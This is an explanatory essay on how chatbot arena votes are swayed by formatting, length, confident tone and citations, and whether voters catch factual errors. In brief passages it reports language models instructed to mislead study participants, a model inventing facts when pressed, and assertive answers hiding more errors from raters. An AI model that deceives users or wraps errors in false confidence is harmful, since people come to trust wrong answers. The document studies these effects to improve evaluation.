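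A fairer test is to compare both rankings with scores that don't depend on votes. If formatting leads voters away from the more capable model, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to those from tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues made this comparison using seven benchmarks, including Epoch AI's combined index. The table gives the correlation between each benchmark's ranking and three versions of the French ranking.

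| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw votes | Formatting held equal | All features held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
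| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Holding formatting equal lowered the correlation in all seven comparisons, but the 95 percent interval for each change includes zero. The seven results also aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several comparisons. A large increase in the correlation is unlikely in the two largest comparisons, where the intervals extend only to +0.054 for the Epoch index and +0.035 for GPQA Diamond.

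The Epoch index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that move most on the live table, so we can't tell from the comparison whether those moves were corrections. When the researchers used Arena's rankings instead of benchmarks, holding formatting equal raised the correlation by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals again included zero, and two arenas can agree without either measuring capability accurately.

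Even a clear result would have left part of the question open, because none of these benchmarks measures whether an answer is easy to use. Numbered steps help the person at the radiator whatever the model scores in graduate-level science. The comparison does undermine the claim that style control gives a truer ranking of ability than the raw votes do. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

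### Why votes alone can't settle it

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 battles, one answer has clear headings and lists and the other is plain text. The formatted answer is also the more complete one in 700 of them, because models that format well tend to be good at other things too.

Two groups of voters could favor formatted answers equally often for different reasons. Over 1,000 battles, careful voters read everything, ignore the formatting and always choose the more complete answer, which is the formatted one 700 times. Hasty voters choose the formatted answer on sight in 400 battles and choose at random in the other 600, so they also pick it 700 times on average. A researcher who sees only the formatting and the votes gets the same coefficient from both groups, and style control makes the same correction to both. That correction removes a bias if the voters were hasty, but a difference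 in quality if they were careful.

The formula can't be corrected by adding completeness, because a program can count the four style features but not how well an answer serves the person who asked. LMSYS gave the example of a model that works through a problem step by step. The working makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so the coefficient for length includes some of the effect of the reasoning.

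Zilinskas and colleagues looked for other evidence in their data and found that all of it fits both explanations. For instance, models with higher ratings use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which could be because formatting wins votes or because developers who build good models also teach them to format their answers.

To separate the groups, an arena could show voters the same text with and without its formatting. The careful voters would split evenly, since both versions are equally complete, while the hasty ones would still choose the formatted version 70 percent of the time. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments on arenas.

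Such an experiment would show whether formatting wins votes by itself, but a win wouldn't prove bias, because formatting may make an answer more useful. The person at the radiator would choose the numbered steps over a paragraph with exactly the same words, and with good reason. To find out whether formatting helps, researchers would also have to measure, for example, how quickly people find the step they need in each version or how much they remember the next day. For teaching materials, Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, highlighting and similar signals improved both what people remembered and how well they applied it. Learning from a textbook isn't the same as choosing between two answers, but this evidence suggests a good reason for voters to like a clear layout.

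### Experiments with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came close to the experiment that arenas haven't run. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write answers. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to increase one feature, with an instruction to change nothing else, and rewrote the result to reduce the same feature. Comparing the two rewrites with each other keeps the general effects of rewriting from skewing the result. Three paid participants judged each pair, and the majority decided.

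People disliked padding, preferring the longer version in only 33.7 percent of the pairs with a clear majority (30 of 89). They liked technical jargon even less, choosing it in 20.9 percent. But they chose the more structured version about as often as a set of reward models did, which was 89.5 percent of the time.

With the content roughly fixed, voters preferred shorter answers and clearer layout. This suggests that when long answers win on arenas, it is largely because of their content, whereas people like a clear layout for its own sake. If so, it is a mistake to treat length and formatting as a single style factor. Adjusting for length risks removing credit for content, while adjusting for layout removes credit for something people want even when it adds no content.

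But the rewrites weren't perfect. In the researchers' example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a much longer one, with stiff phrases such as "muscular fortification" and added details about jogging for 30 minutes a day. Participants may have rejected the stiff prose more than the length. They also judged answers to other people's questions and had to explain every choice in writing, which probably made them more careful than people voting on Arena.

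Lawyers reacted quite differently to length in a study of legal work. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write memos, checklists and other documents with instructions to do excellent, good or intermediate work. Practising lawyers usually preferred the document written to the higher standard, but it was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. To test how much length mattered, the researchers regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the stronger one by about the same margin. For example, a 700-word document paired with a 1,000-word one would be regenerated at about 1,300 words.

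Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They had preferred the excellent document in 70.3 percent of the original pairs, and now they preferred it in 43.7 percent. Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*, by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703

0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

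Subtracting one equation from the other gives *L* = 0.133, and so *Q* = 0.070. On this assumption, length is associated with about two thirds of the original advantage. The interval is wide because only 12 people took part. In the original pairs, a bigger gap in length didn't make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer document, so they may have responded to which document was longer but not much to the size of the difference.

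Yang and colleagues rightly avoid calling this a bias, because a model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may add analysis that a client would pay for. The participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment saw the same points in more words, while the lawyers saw new documents. We can't tell from either group's choices how voters treat a long answer whose extra paragraphs are relevant but unnecessary, which is probably the most common kind on an arena.

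The way an answer appears on the screen can also affect votes, though this probably doesn't change the quality of the text. Chatbots normally show their text a few words at a time, as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares these answers with replayed ones that appeared all at once. Replayed answers lost votes, with a penalty of 19 percentage points in battles with short answers and 48 points in those with long ones, although a pooled test didn't confirm that the penalty grows with length. Voters also seemed less likely to credit a replayed answer with clear formatting. Perhaps text is harder to take in when it appears all at once, or perhaps people think an instant answer took less effort.

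Voters don't always favor longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-play answers using detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the winner was longer in only 51 percent of comparisons. The instructions may have reduced any preference for length, but the median difference in length was just three tokens, so such a preference had little chance to show.

Presentation may sway LLM judges more than it sways people. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting and model training, gives cases in which GPT-4 preferred one of two answers, then switched to the other once it had bold text or lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the reward models preferred the padded answers 60.1 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as people did. An arena that replaced its voters with models to avoid the influence of presentation could easily increase it.

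### Fluency when grammar is no longer the problem

The leading models on Arena today rarely make grammatical errors in English, such as "it depends of route" in the Kilimanjaro answer. When both answers are grammatical, voters can't favor one for its grammar, so this part of fluency now does little to distinguish the top models.

People still seem to care about grammar. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, and these judges rated answers with grammatical errors lower than those with factual errors. A model that started making grammatical errors would probably lose votes quickly.

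Models now write clearly enough to compete with professionals. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared passages by scientists with paraphrases by language models. They tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, although they preferred the originals for a substantial share of the texts. This fits the French result that readability scores add little once the other features of an answer are known, because readability can't explain many votes if nearly every answer is easy to read.

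The rest of fluency is closer to good style, such as whether the prose repeats itself and sounds natural. Vocabulary variety may capture some of that. Zilinskas and colleagues also tried a more direct measure, using a French language model to score how predictable the wording is, on the assumption that unnatural phrases are harder to predict. In an earlier version of their data, this score added nothing beyond length and readability, and they didn't repeat the test on the new release.

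Models may still differ in basic fluency in languages with less training text. *SAGA* (2026) describes a method for training models to write better in Nordic languages. Native speakers compared the trained model's continuations of a text with the original model's. Leaving out ties, they chose the trained model's text 78 percent of the time in Icelandic and 70 percent in Danish. When its text was no longer than the other, they chose it 77 percent of the time in Icelandic and 76 percent in Danish, so length is unlikely to explain the preference.

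The samples were small, with 48 pairs of texts in Icelandic and 42 in Danish, and neither model was a leading chatbot. The speakers also gave an overall preference, which may reflect a continuation's content as well as its grammar. An arena could test this more firmly by asking native speakers to mark the language errors in both answers for a sample of battles, then comparing the marks with the votes. If Icelandic voters regularly chose the answer with fewer errors, and English answers had almost no errors, developers would have to interpret Icelandic votes as partly a measure of correct language, which English votes would barely measure.

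## Whether voters notice factual errors

Reading the two Kilimanjaro answers takes about ten seconds, and looking up the height in a reliable source takes a minute or more. Most battles would take far longer to check. Arena found an average of five checkable claims in each text answer, so a voter checking both answers would have about ten to look up. Answers have also grown longer, from an average of 269 tokens in the battles that LMSYS had collected by January 2024 to 800 in the battles from 2024 and 2025 that Fradkin, Si and Zervas analysed in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Two 800-token answers come to around 1,200 words, which would take five minutes to read carefully before any checking.

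Voters gain little from checking an answer's facts, because they are unpaid and vote before they use the answer. For example, a quiz writer who votes for an answer with two digits swapped finds out when a contestant objects, after the vote has been counted in the ranking.

People notice some failures without looking anything up. Huang and colleagues included test battles in their small arena where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 261 of 269. An off-topic answer is much easier to recognise than a wrong altitude, however. The researchers also counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Together with other filters for careless voting, this removed 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 125 of 1,444 in the second, so most votes came from people who had time to read what they judged.

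People who know a subject can spot errors without checking, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One relied on odd phrasing to spot errors, which works less well as models write better.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Of the 12 responses with factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up. Many of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. Some were false statistics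 that reputable sources repeat, so a voter who quickly looked them up might have found the same mistake.

### Fact-checking 160 battles

For its 2024 paper, LMSYS tested how often users' votes match the judgement of people who check the facts. It randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, read the prompts and answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. They checked the facts with a search engine and chose the answer they preferred, spending three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 also judged the battles. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

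| Judges compared | Battles with Llama-2-13B (%) | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8 | 79.4 |
| Voter and GPT-4 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer, where a reasonable person could prefer either response. It found that voters disagreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points more often than experts disagreed with each other, and attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

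Supporters of voting can point out that voters agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1. In the Llama battles, however, agreement between voters and experts was 12 to 17 points lower than agreement between the experts. Critics can cite this gap and LMSYS's own explanation for it.

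But high agreement was easy to reach in this test, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its opponents. Voters chose it in 81.2 percent of the Llama battles and expert 1 chose it in 89.4 percent. If their choices had been unrelated from one battle to the next, they would still have agreed about 75 percent of the time:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

They actually agreed 72.8 percent of the time. The chance calculation treats every judgement as a win or a loss, and allowing ties would lower the chance figure. For the other three pairings of voter and expert, the same calculation gives chance agreement of 67 to 73 percent, and observed agreement was 5 to 12 points higher. Voters' choices in individual battles therefore carried some information about what a fact-checker would prefer, but much less than an agreement rate like 78 percent suggests.

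For *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, three experts judged 100 battles. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random votes. *Search Arena* uses this result to show that people weren't voting at random. It treats the winning answer as the one that better fits the user's preferences, not as the correct one.

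Neither test isolates the battles in which only one answer contained a factual error. If such an error should have decided one battle in ten and voters missed it every time, overall agreement would fall by only ten percentage points.

### How missed errors shrink a model's lead

Experts and voters in LMSYS's test agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the three models, but the experts gave it a bigger lead. It beat Llama in 81.2 percent of the votes and in 89.4 and 86.9 percent of the two experts' judgements. It beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76.3 percent of the votes and in 82.5 and 89.4 percent of the experts' judgements. When these percentages are converted to ratings, the experts gave it a lead 66 to 167 points larger than the voters did, depending on the expert and the opponent.

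The stronger model's lead would narrow if voters missed errors that the weaker model makes more often, but it would also narrow if some votes were random.

Votes can understate a difference in accuracy when voters miss errors. Suppose model A makes an error in 20 percent of its answers and model B in 10 percent, and the two are equally good in every other way. A voter who notices an error in only one of the answers chooses the other, and everyone else picks at random. If voters noticed every error, B would win 55 percent of the votes and A 45 percent, a ten-point gap equal to the gap in accuracy.

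Suppose model A makes a factual error in 20 percent of its answers and model B in 10 percent. If voters notice only a quarter of these errors, they see one in 5 percent of A's answers and 2.5 percent of B's. If they vote against an answer when they notice an error only in that one, and otherwise split evenly, B wins 51.25 percent of the battles and A wins 48.75 percent. A ten-point gap in accuracy then produces a 2.5-point gap in votes.

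B's lead on the rating scale falls from 35 points to 9. Confirming the larger lead would take about 400 direct battles, and confirming the smaller one would take more than 6,000.

Arena collects enough votes to detect even small gaps between models that have competed for long enough. In this example, more votes would rank the models correctly because voters miss the same share of each model's errors. If one model's errors are harder to spot than the other's, more votes could make the wrong ranking look certain.

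### Errors in a confident tone

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the classic evidence on whether people notice factual errors. The models tested are long out of date, but few later studies have separated what people like from what they notice as carefully.

The study used 900 texts, most of them written by four models, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of paid crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, refusals and repetition. Using separate groups mattered because people who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

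The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. Part of this difference may be due to poor marking, since the estimated effect of an error shrinks if the people marking errors often miss it.

As a control, researchers in the same study sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different prompt. Such a text is irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these texts as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and let it affect their judgement of particular errors.

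In a second experiment, the researchers instructed five models to write in different tones. They asked for some answers to be authoritative and persuasive, as if written by someone who knew the subject well, and others to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd (%) | Factual errors, researchers (%) | Crowd figure as a share of researchers' (%) |
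|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21 |
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9 |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. Difficult vocabulary did not have this effect on the workers, so they were responding more to how confident an answer sounded than to how expert it sounded.

Unlike Arena's voters, the workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for several kinds of error.

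The last column is only a rough estimate of the share of errors people noticed. The researchers' figures are based on about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The crowd figure is based on the majority view of several workers, so an error that only one in four spotted would count as missed. The difference between the cautious and assertive answers is too large for these problems to fully explain.

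Such a contrast would reverse the result in the earlier example. Suppose model A, which errs twice as often as model B, is assertive, and voters notice 9 percent of its errors. Model B is cautious, and voters notice 57 percent of its errors. They would then notice an error in 1.8 percent of A's answers and 5.7 percent of B's, so A would win about 52 percent of the battles and lead by 14 rating points.

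### Confidence, length and trust with newer models

Newer studies also find that people miss many errors, although most show participants one answer at a time. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. For each question, GPT-5 supplied a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

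Participants could have caught these errors without a search engine, because the conclusion no longer followed from the analysis above it. Yet they rejected only about 25 percent of the short wrong answers, 54 percent of the medium-length ones and 31 percent of the long ones. They also rejected about 28 percent of the short correct answers, so they couldn't tell right from wrong when answers were short.

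Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may help people think critically. Their evidence is weak because each question came with an answer of only one length. The seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, so each length had only two or three questions, and those with medium answers may have been easier. The confidence intervals are also wide, at 36 to 71 percent for medium answers and 17 to 49 percent for long ones. The more reliable result is that people accepted most of the wrong answers even when asked directly whether they were correct.

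People can keep trusting a language model after it has repeatedly misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions about scientific reasoning with advice from language models, some of which had instructions to mislead them. People learned to rely more on helpful advisers than on unhelpful ones, but after four errors in a row, an unhelpful adviser still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. Models that argued for the truth were no more persuasive than models that argued for a falsehood. Arena's models have no instructions to mislead, but its voters also get less warning, because they face a new pair of anonymous models in each battle and have no record of those models' past errors.

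Explanations don't reliably help people notice errors either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Good writing may also hide errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Training on human approval may make errors harder to spot too.

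Arena voters see two answers, which gives them an advantage over the people in most of these experiments. If one answer gives a mountain's height as 5,895 metres and the other as 5,985, a voter who doesn't know the height can still tell that at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies and sources both reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, although irrelevant citations can also win votes. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is right, and there won't be one if both models make the same mistake or only one mentions the fact.

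### Evidence that accuracy wins votes

Fradkin and colleagues judge voters more favourably. They analysed 128,317 English-language battles from Arena and found that people valued accuracy most, ahead of style.

A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The study then estimated how this score and 13 other features of the answers, such as length, headers, tables and tone, affected the vote, allowing for differences between models, prompts and users. The importance of accuracy varied with the prompt, and some users cared about it much more than others.

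The researchers assumed that a less accurate answer is never better, all else being equal. This rules out a preference for false answers, but the estimated penalty for inaccuracy could still have been close to zero. The accuracy scores are a bigger worry because GLM 5.2, which assigned them, was given only the prompt and the answer. It may have missed the same plausible errors as the voters, or given high marks to answers that merely looked reliable. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample, the two models' scores fell in the same category (low, medium or high) for an estimated 81 percent of answers.

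The scores probably also reflect obvious failures. About 15 percent of the answers scored 3 or less, and these may have addressed the wrong question or contained code that didn't run. Voters could vote against all of these answers and still fail to notice most wrong dates.

This result and Arena's finding that models' preference and factuality scores are only weakly related can both be true, because accuracy varies much more between answers from the same model than between models. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, differences between models' averages account for only 9 percent of the variation in accuracy scores. A voter may choose the more accurate answer in many battles where one model happens to do well and the other badly, but these choices mostly cancel out over thousands of battles between models with similar average accuracy. The ratings therefore depend more on consistent differences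 between models, such as style.

Pairwise votes may be better evidence about individual answers than about which model is more accurate. A company looking for examples of good answers could learn something from the votes, even if the ranking is little help to a quiz writer choosing a model to look up a fact such as a height.

### When the better charts are in the weaker report

A data analysis is much harder to check than a short factual answer. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena where people upload their own data and ask for an analysis. Two models separately write and run code, and each produces a report. The user compares the reports without knowing which model wrote which. Over four months, the researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. The PDF reports averaged 13 pages and nearly 3,200 words.

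Users gave optional reasons for their choice in 1,751 cases, citing "more complete" in 61 percent of them and "more accurate" in 48.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first when the researchers counted only the votes that mentioned accuracy. Voters evidently care about accuracy, or at least believe they are rewarding it, but choosing "more accurate" doesn't show that a voter reran the analysis.

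Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the battles. The models agreed with the human votes about two-thirds of the time. One of the largest differences concerned charts. When one report had more figures than the other, people picked it 69.7 percent of the time, while the models picked it 56.7 percent of the time on average.

In 37 battles, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Two of the judges chose the more correct report 78.4 percent of the time, the third 67.6 percent, and the human voters 40.5 percent (15 of the 37 battles).

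One of the battles concerned survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's relapse. The analysis has to allow for the unfinished records of patients who haven't relapsed when the study ends. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking, which had stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of the judges explained that Terra's report handled unfinished records properly and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Someone without statistical training could miss both problems even after reading the two reports carefully.

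The comparison is partly circular, because the judges who tended to choose the more correct report had also decided which report was more correct. A judge might also mistake a long list of caveats for rigour. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that automated judging can undervalue clear communication. Arena has found that judges favour their own answers, but that can't easily explain the survival example, in which a Claude judge voted against a Claude report.

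The sample is also small, with 15 choices out of 37, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 57 percent. The votes therefore don't show that people prefer the less correct report when it looks better. Voters may ignore correctness in such cases, or be unable to detect it, and favor the charts only slightly.

These battles also made up only about 7 percent of the sample. In the rest, the judges didn't agree on such a conflict, and a voter who followed the charts would not necessarily have chosen the weaker analysis. But for a hospital choosing a model to analyse patient records, the uncommon cases may matter most. An independent statistician's verdict on each of the 37 pairs would be a much better test than the judges' labels.

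### Surge AI's case against the votes

The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It blames voters who "spend two seconds skimming" and then choose whatever looks impressive. Surge sells human data labeling and answer evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in doubting that unpaid volunteers can do this work well.

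Surge gives two examples of false answers that won. In the first, someone asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed it when Dorothy first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it when she arrives in Oz. A fan of the film would know this, but other voters would have to find the scene to check.

The other winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter. A voter could check this with school geometry, but would first have to suspect a mistake.

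Both examples show that a false answer can beat a true one even when the error is about a fact central to the question. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because a critic looking through 500 votes will pick the most striking cases.

Surge's 52 percent disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If voters and reviewers had only two options, random voting would produce 50 percent disagreement, so the votes would be no better than chance by Surge's standards. LMSYS's experts disagreed with voters only 17 to 27 percent of the time, and the experts on Search Arena 32 percent. The gap would be easier to understand if Surge also counted a disagreement when its reviewer called a tie and the voter picked a winner, or the reverse. In Fradkin and colleagues' sample, about a third of Arena votes were "tie" or "both are bad", so ties could account for many disagreements that have nothing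 to do with facts, and differences in taste would add more.

Surge's claim about two seconds is probably exaggerated. Most of the votes in Huang and colleagues' arena passed a check on reading time, although some of those voters were attending a research conference and may have been unusually patient. Surge also says that Arena has no quality control, but in 2024 LMSYS was already testing a way to detect careless voters. That method detects odd voting patterns, so it wouldn't catch a sincere voter who believes the answer about the cake pan.

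Arena's post on its factuality ranking doesn't mention Surge, but it accepts part of the criticism by conceding that a long answer full of facts can win by seeming comprehensive even as it introduces errors. Arena still ranks models on votes, though, while Surge thinks the votes can't be fixed. Arena also found that 87 percent of claims in text answers are true, which suggests that the cases Surge describes, where voters reward complete hallucinations, are unusual. The typical missed error is more likely to be one false sentence among several true ones.

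Arena has both votes and fact-checks for many of the same battles, so it could measure how often answers with such errors win. It could limit the count to battles in which only one answer contains a clear falsehood and the two answers are similar in length and layout.

Even that count would combine voters who missed an error with voters who saw it and didn't mind. An experiment could separate them by showing half the voters an answer with Kilimanjaro's correct height and the other half the same answer with two digits of the height swapped. After voting, everyone would mark any statement they believed was false. The hiker might vote for the answer with the wrong height because it gives the length of the climb, and then mark the height as false. If the quiz writer voted for that answer and marked nothing, they missed the error.

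## Whether citations and expert voters tie votes more closely to accuracy

The quiz writer would have a better chance of catching the swapped digits if the answer linked to a page with Kilimanjaro's height, or if they had climbed the mountain. Voters on Search Arena see links like this because the models attach them to their claims. Other arenas rely on voters' own knowledge and accept votes only from scientists, doctors or lawyers.

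When one of two answers contained planted mistakes in numbers, names or dates, annotators who picked a winner chose the other answer 77 percent of the time, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Links to sources could raise that figure, but only for voters who open them. For other voters, links may only make an answer look well researched.

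### What the links lead to

Search Arena collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks in spring 2025. About a fifth of the prompts were factual lookups, and the rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and step-by-step help.

*Search Arena* added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had added length and formatting. It reports a coefficient of 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55 percent of otherwise even battles.

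They then tested whether the content of the linked pages mattered. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and matched each claim with its link. The researchers downloaded the linked pages, and Gemini classified each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. For example, if an answer gives Kilimanjaro's height as 5,895 metres, a page with the same figure supports the claim, a page that gives 5,985 contradicts it, and a page about hiking boots is irrelevant.

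This was too expensive to do for every conversation, so the researchers sampled about 100 from each of eight prompt types. Some pages failed to download, which left 780 conversations with more than 20,000 pages. That is about 26 pages per conversation, far more than a voter would read.

An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) or irrelevant ones (0.27) would win about 57 percent of otherwise even battles. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the presence of citations may influence voters, whether or not the citations support the claims.

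But 780 conversations can't show that the two effects are equal. By a rough calculation, a coefficient from a sample this size is uncertain by at least 0.14 in either direction, so voters could moderately prefer citations that support the claim without the data revealing it. Answers with more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so part of the 0.27 may come from voters rewarding extra information. And a claim with an irrelevant link can still be true, as when an answer gives the right height but links to the page about boots.

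In another test, the researchers hid the links and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's ordinary text section, where voters had no reason to expect a search. Over 544 battles, the search version won 143 and the plain version 156, with 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, the search version won significantly more often. Since voters couldn't see the sources, they may have preferred these answers because they were more accurate, or because exact dates and figures only made them look reliable.

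Voters' reactions to particular sources are just as hard to interpret. Links to blogs, forums and social media were associated with slightly more wins and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer, although most fact-checkers would not rank the sources that way. But in one case where the answer citing Wikipedia lost, the question was about sports news and the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

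### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 20,832 votes by researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. The project began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When someone asks a question, the software searches a database of academic papers and gives the same 30 excerpts to two models, which each write an answer with citations. The models are instructed to write in plain text, and another model removes any remaining formatting so that voters can't choose an answer for its formatting.

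These voters seemed to distinguish citations that supported a claim from those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, and the other kind had −0.154. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one standard deviation more supporting citations would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 54 percent, and one standard deviation more of the other kind would lower it to about 46 percent.

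| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone | Researchers, some with training |
| Sources | Whatever each model finds on the web | The same 30 excerpts for both models |
| Formatting | Chosen by each model | Plain text |
| Common questions | Lookups, analysis, recommendations | Concepts, recent progress, open problems |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
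| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The table contains several possible explanations other than that experts check citations and the public doesn't. Training may have made the researchers more careful. Plain text removes formatting, which is one of the easiest reasons to prefer an answer. Both models work from the same papers, so neither can win by finding better ones, and how well each uses them matters more. People who ask about recent progress in their field may want to read the cited papers anyway, whereas someone who asks for a laptop recommendation may never open a link.

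The two teams also labelled citations differently. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one group. If the researchers who vote penalize only contradicting citations, the group's coefficient could be negative even if irrelevant citations have no effect on votes. Isolating the effect of expertise would require members of the public to vote on SciArena's own questions and answers.

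The researchers' votes were consistent. In 400 battles, a second expert with a similar background agreed with the first 82 percent of the time, and voters who judged some of their earlier battles again after two weeks or more repeated their choice 94 percent of the time. But this agreement doesn't show that the votes were accurate, because two people from the same field may share its misconceptions or its taste in prose. When Zhao and colleagues examined why OpenAI's o3 model did so well, they listed its professional terminology and clear structure as well as its fuller discussion of the cited papers.

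Agreement rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared long research reports on computer science and agreed only 55 percent of the time. The figure rose to 83 percent when cases where one expert called a tie and another picked a winner no longer counted as full disagreements.

### More sources but fewer citations

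An answer can have many citations because it draws on many papers or because it cites the same few papers after every sentence. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated these two cases. They reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. To measure how varied the citations were, they used entropy:

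variety = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers score 2. If five of the eight go to one paper and one to each of the other three, the score falls to 1.55. Eight citations of eight different papers score 3.

With length and content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of papers cited raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, though this was barely statistically significant. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Researchers seem to prefer answers that draw on several papers without citing too often.

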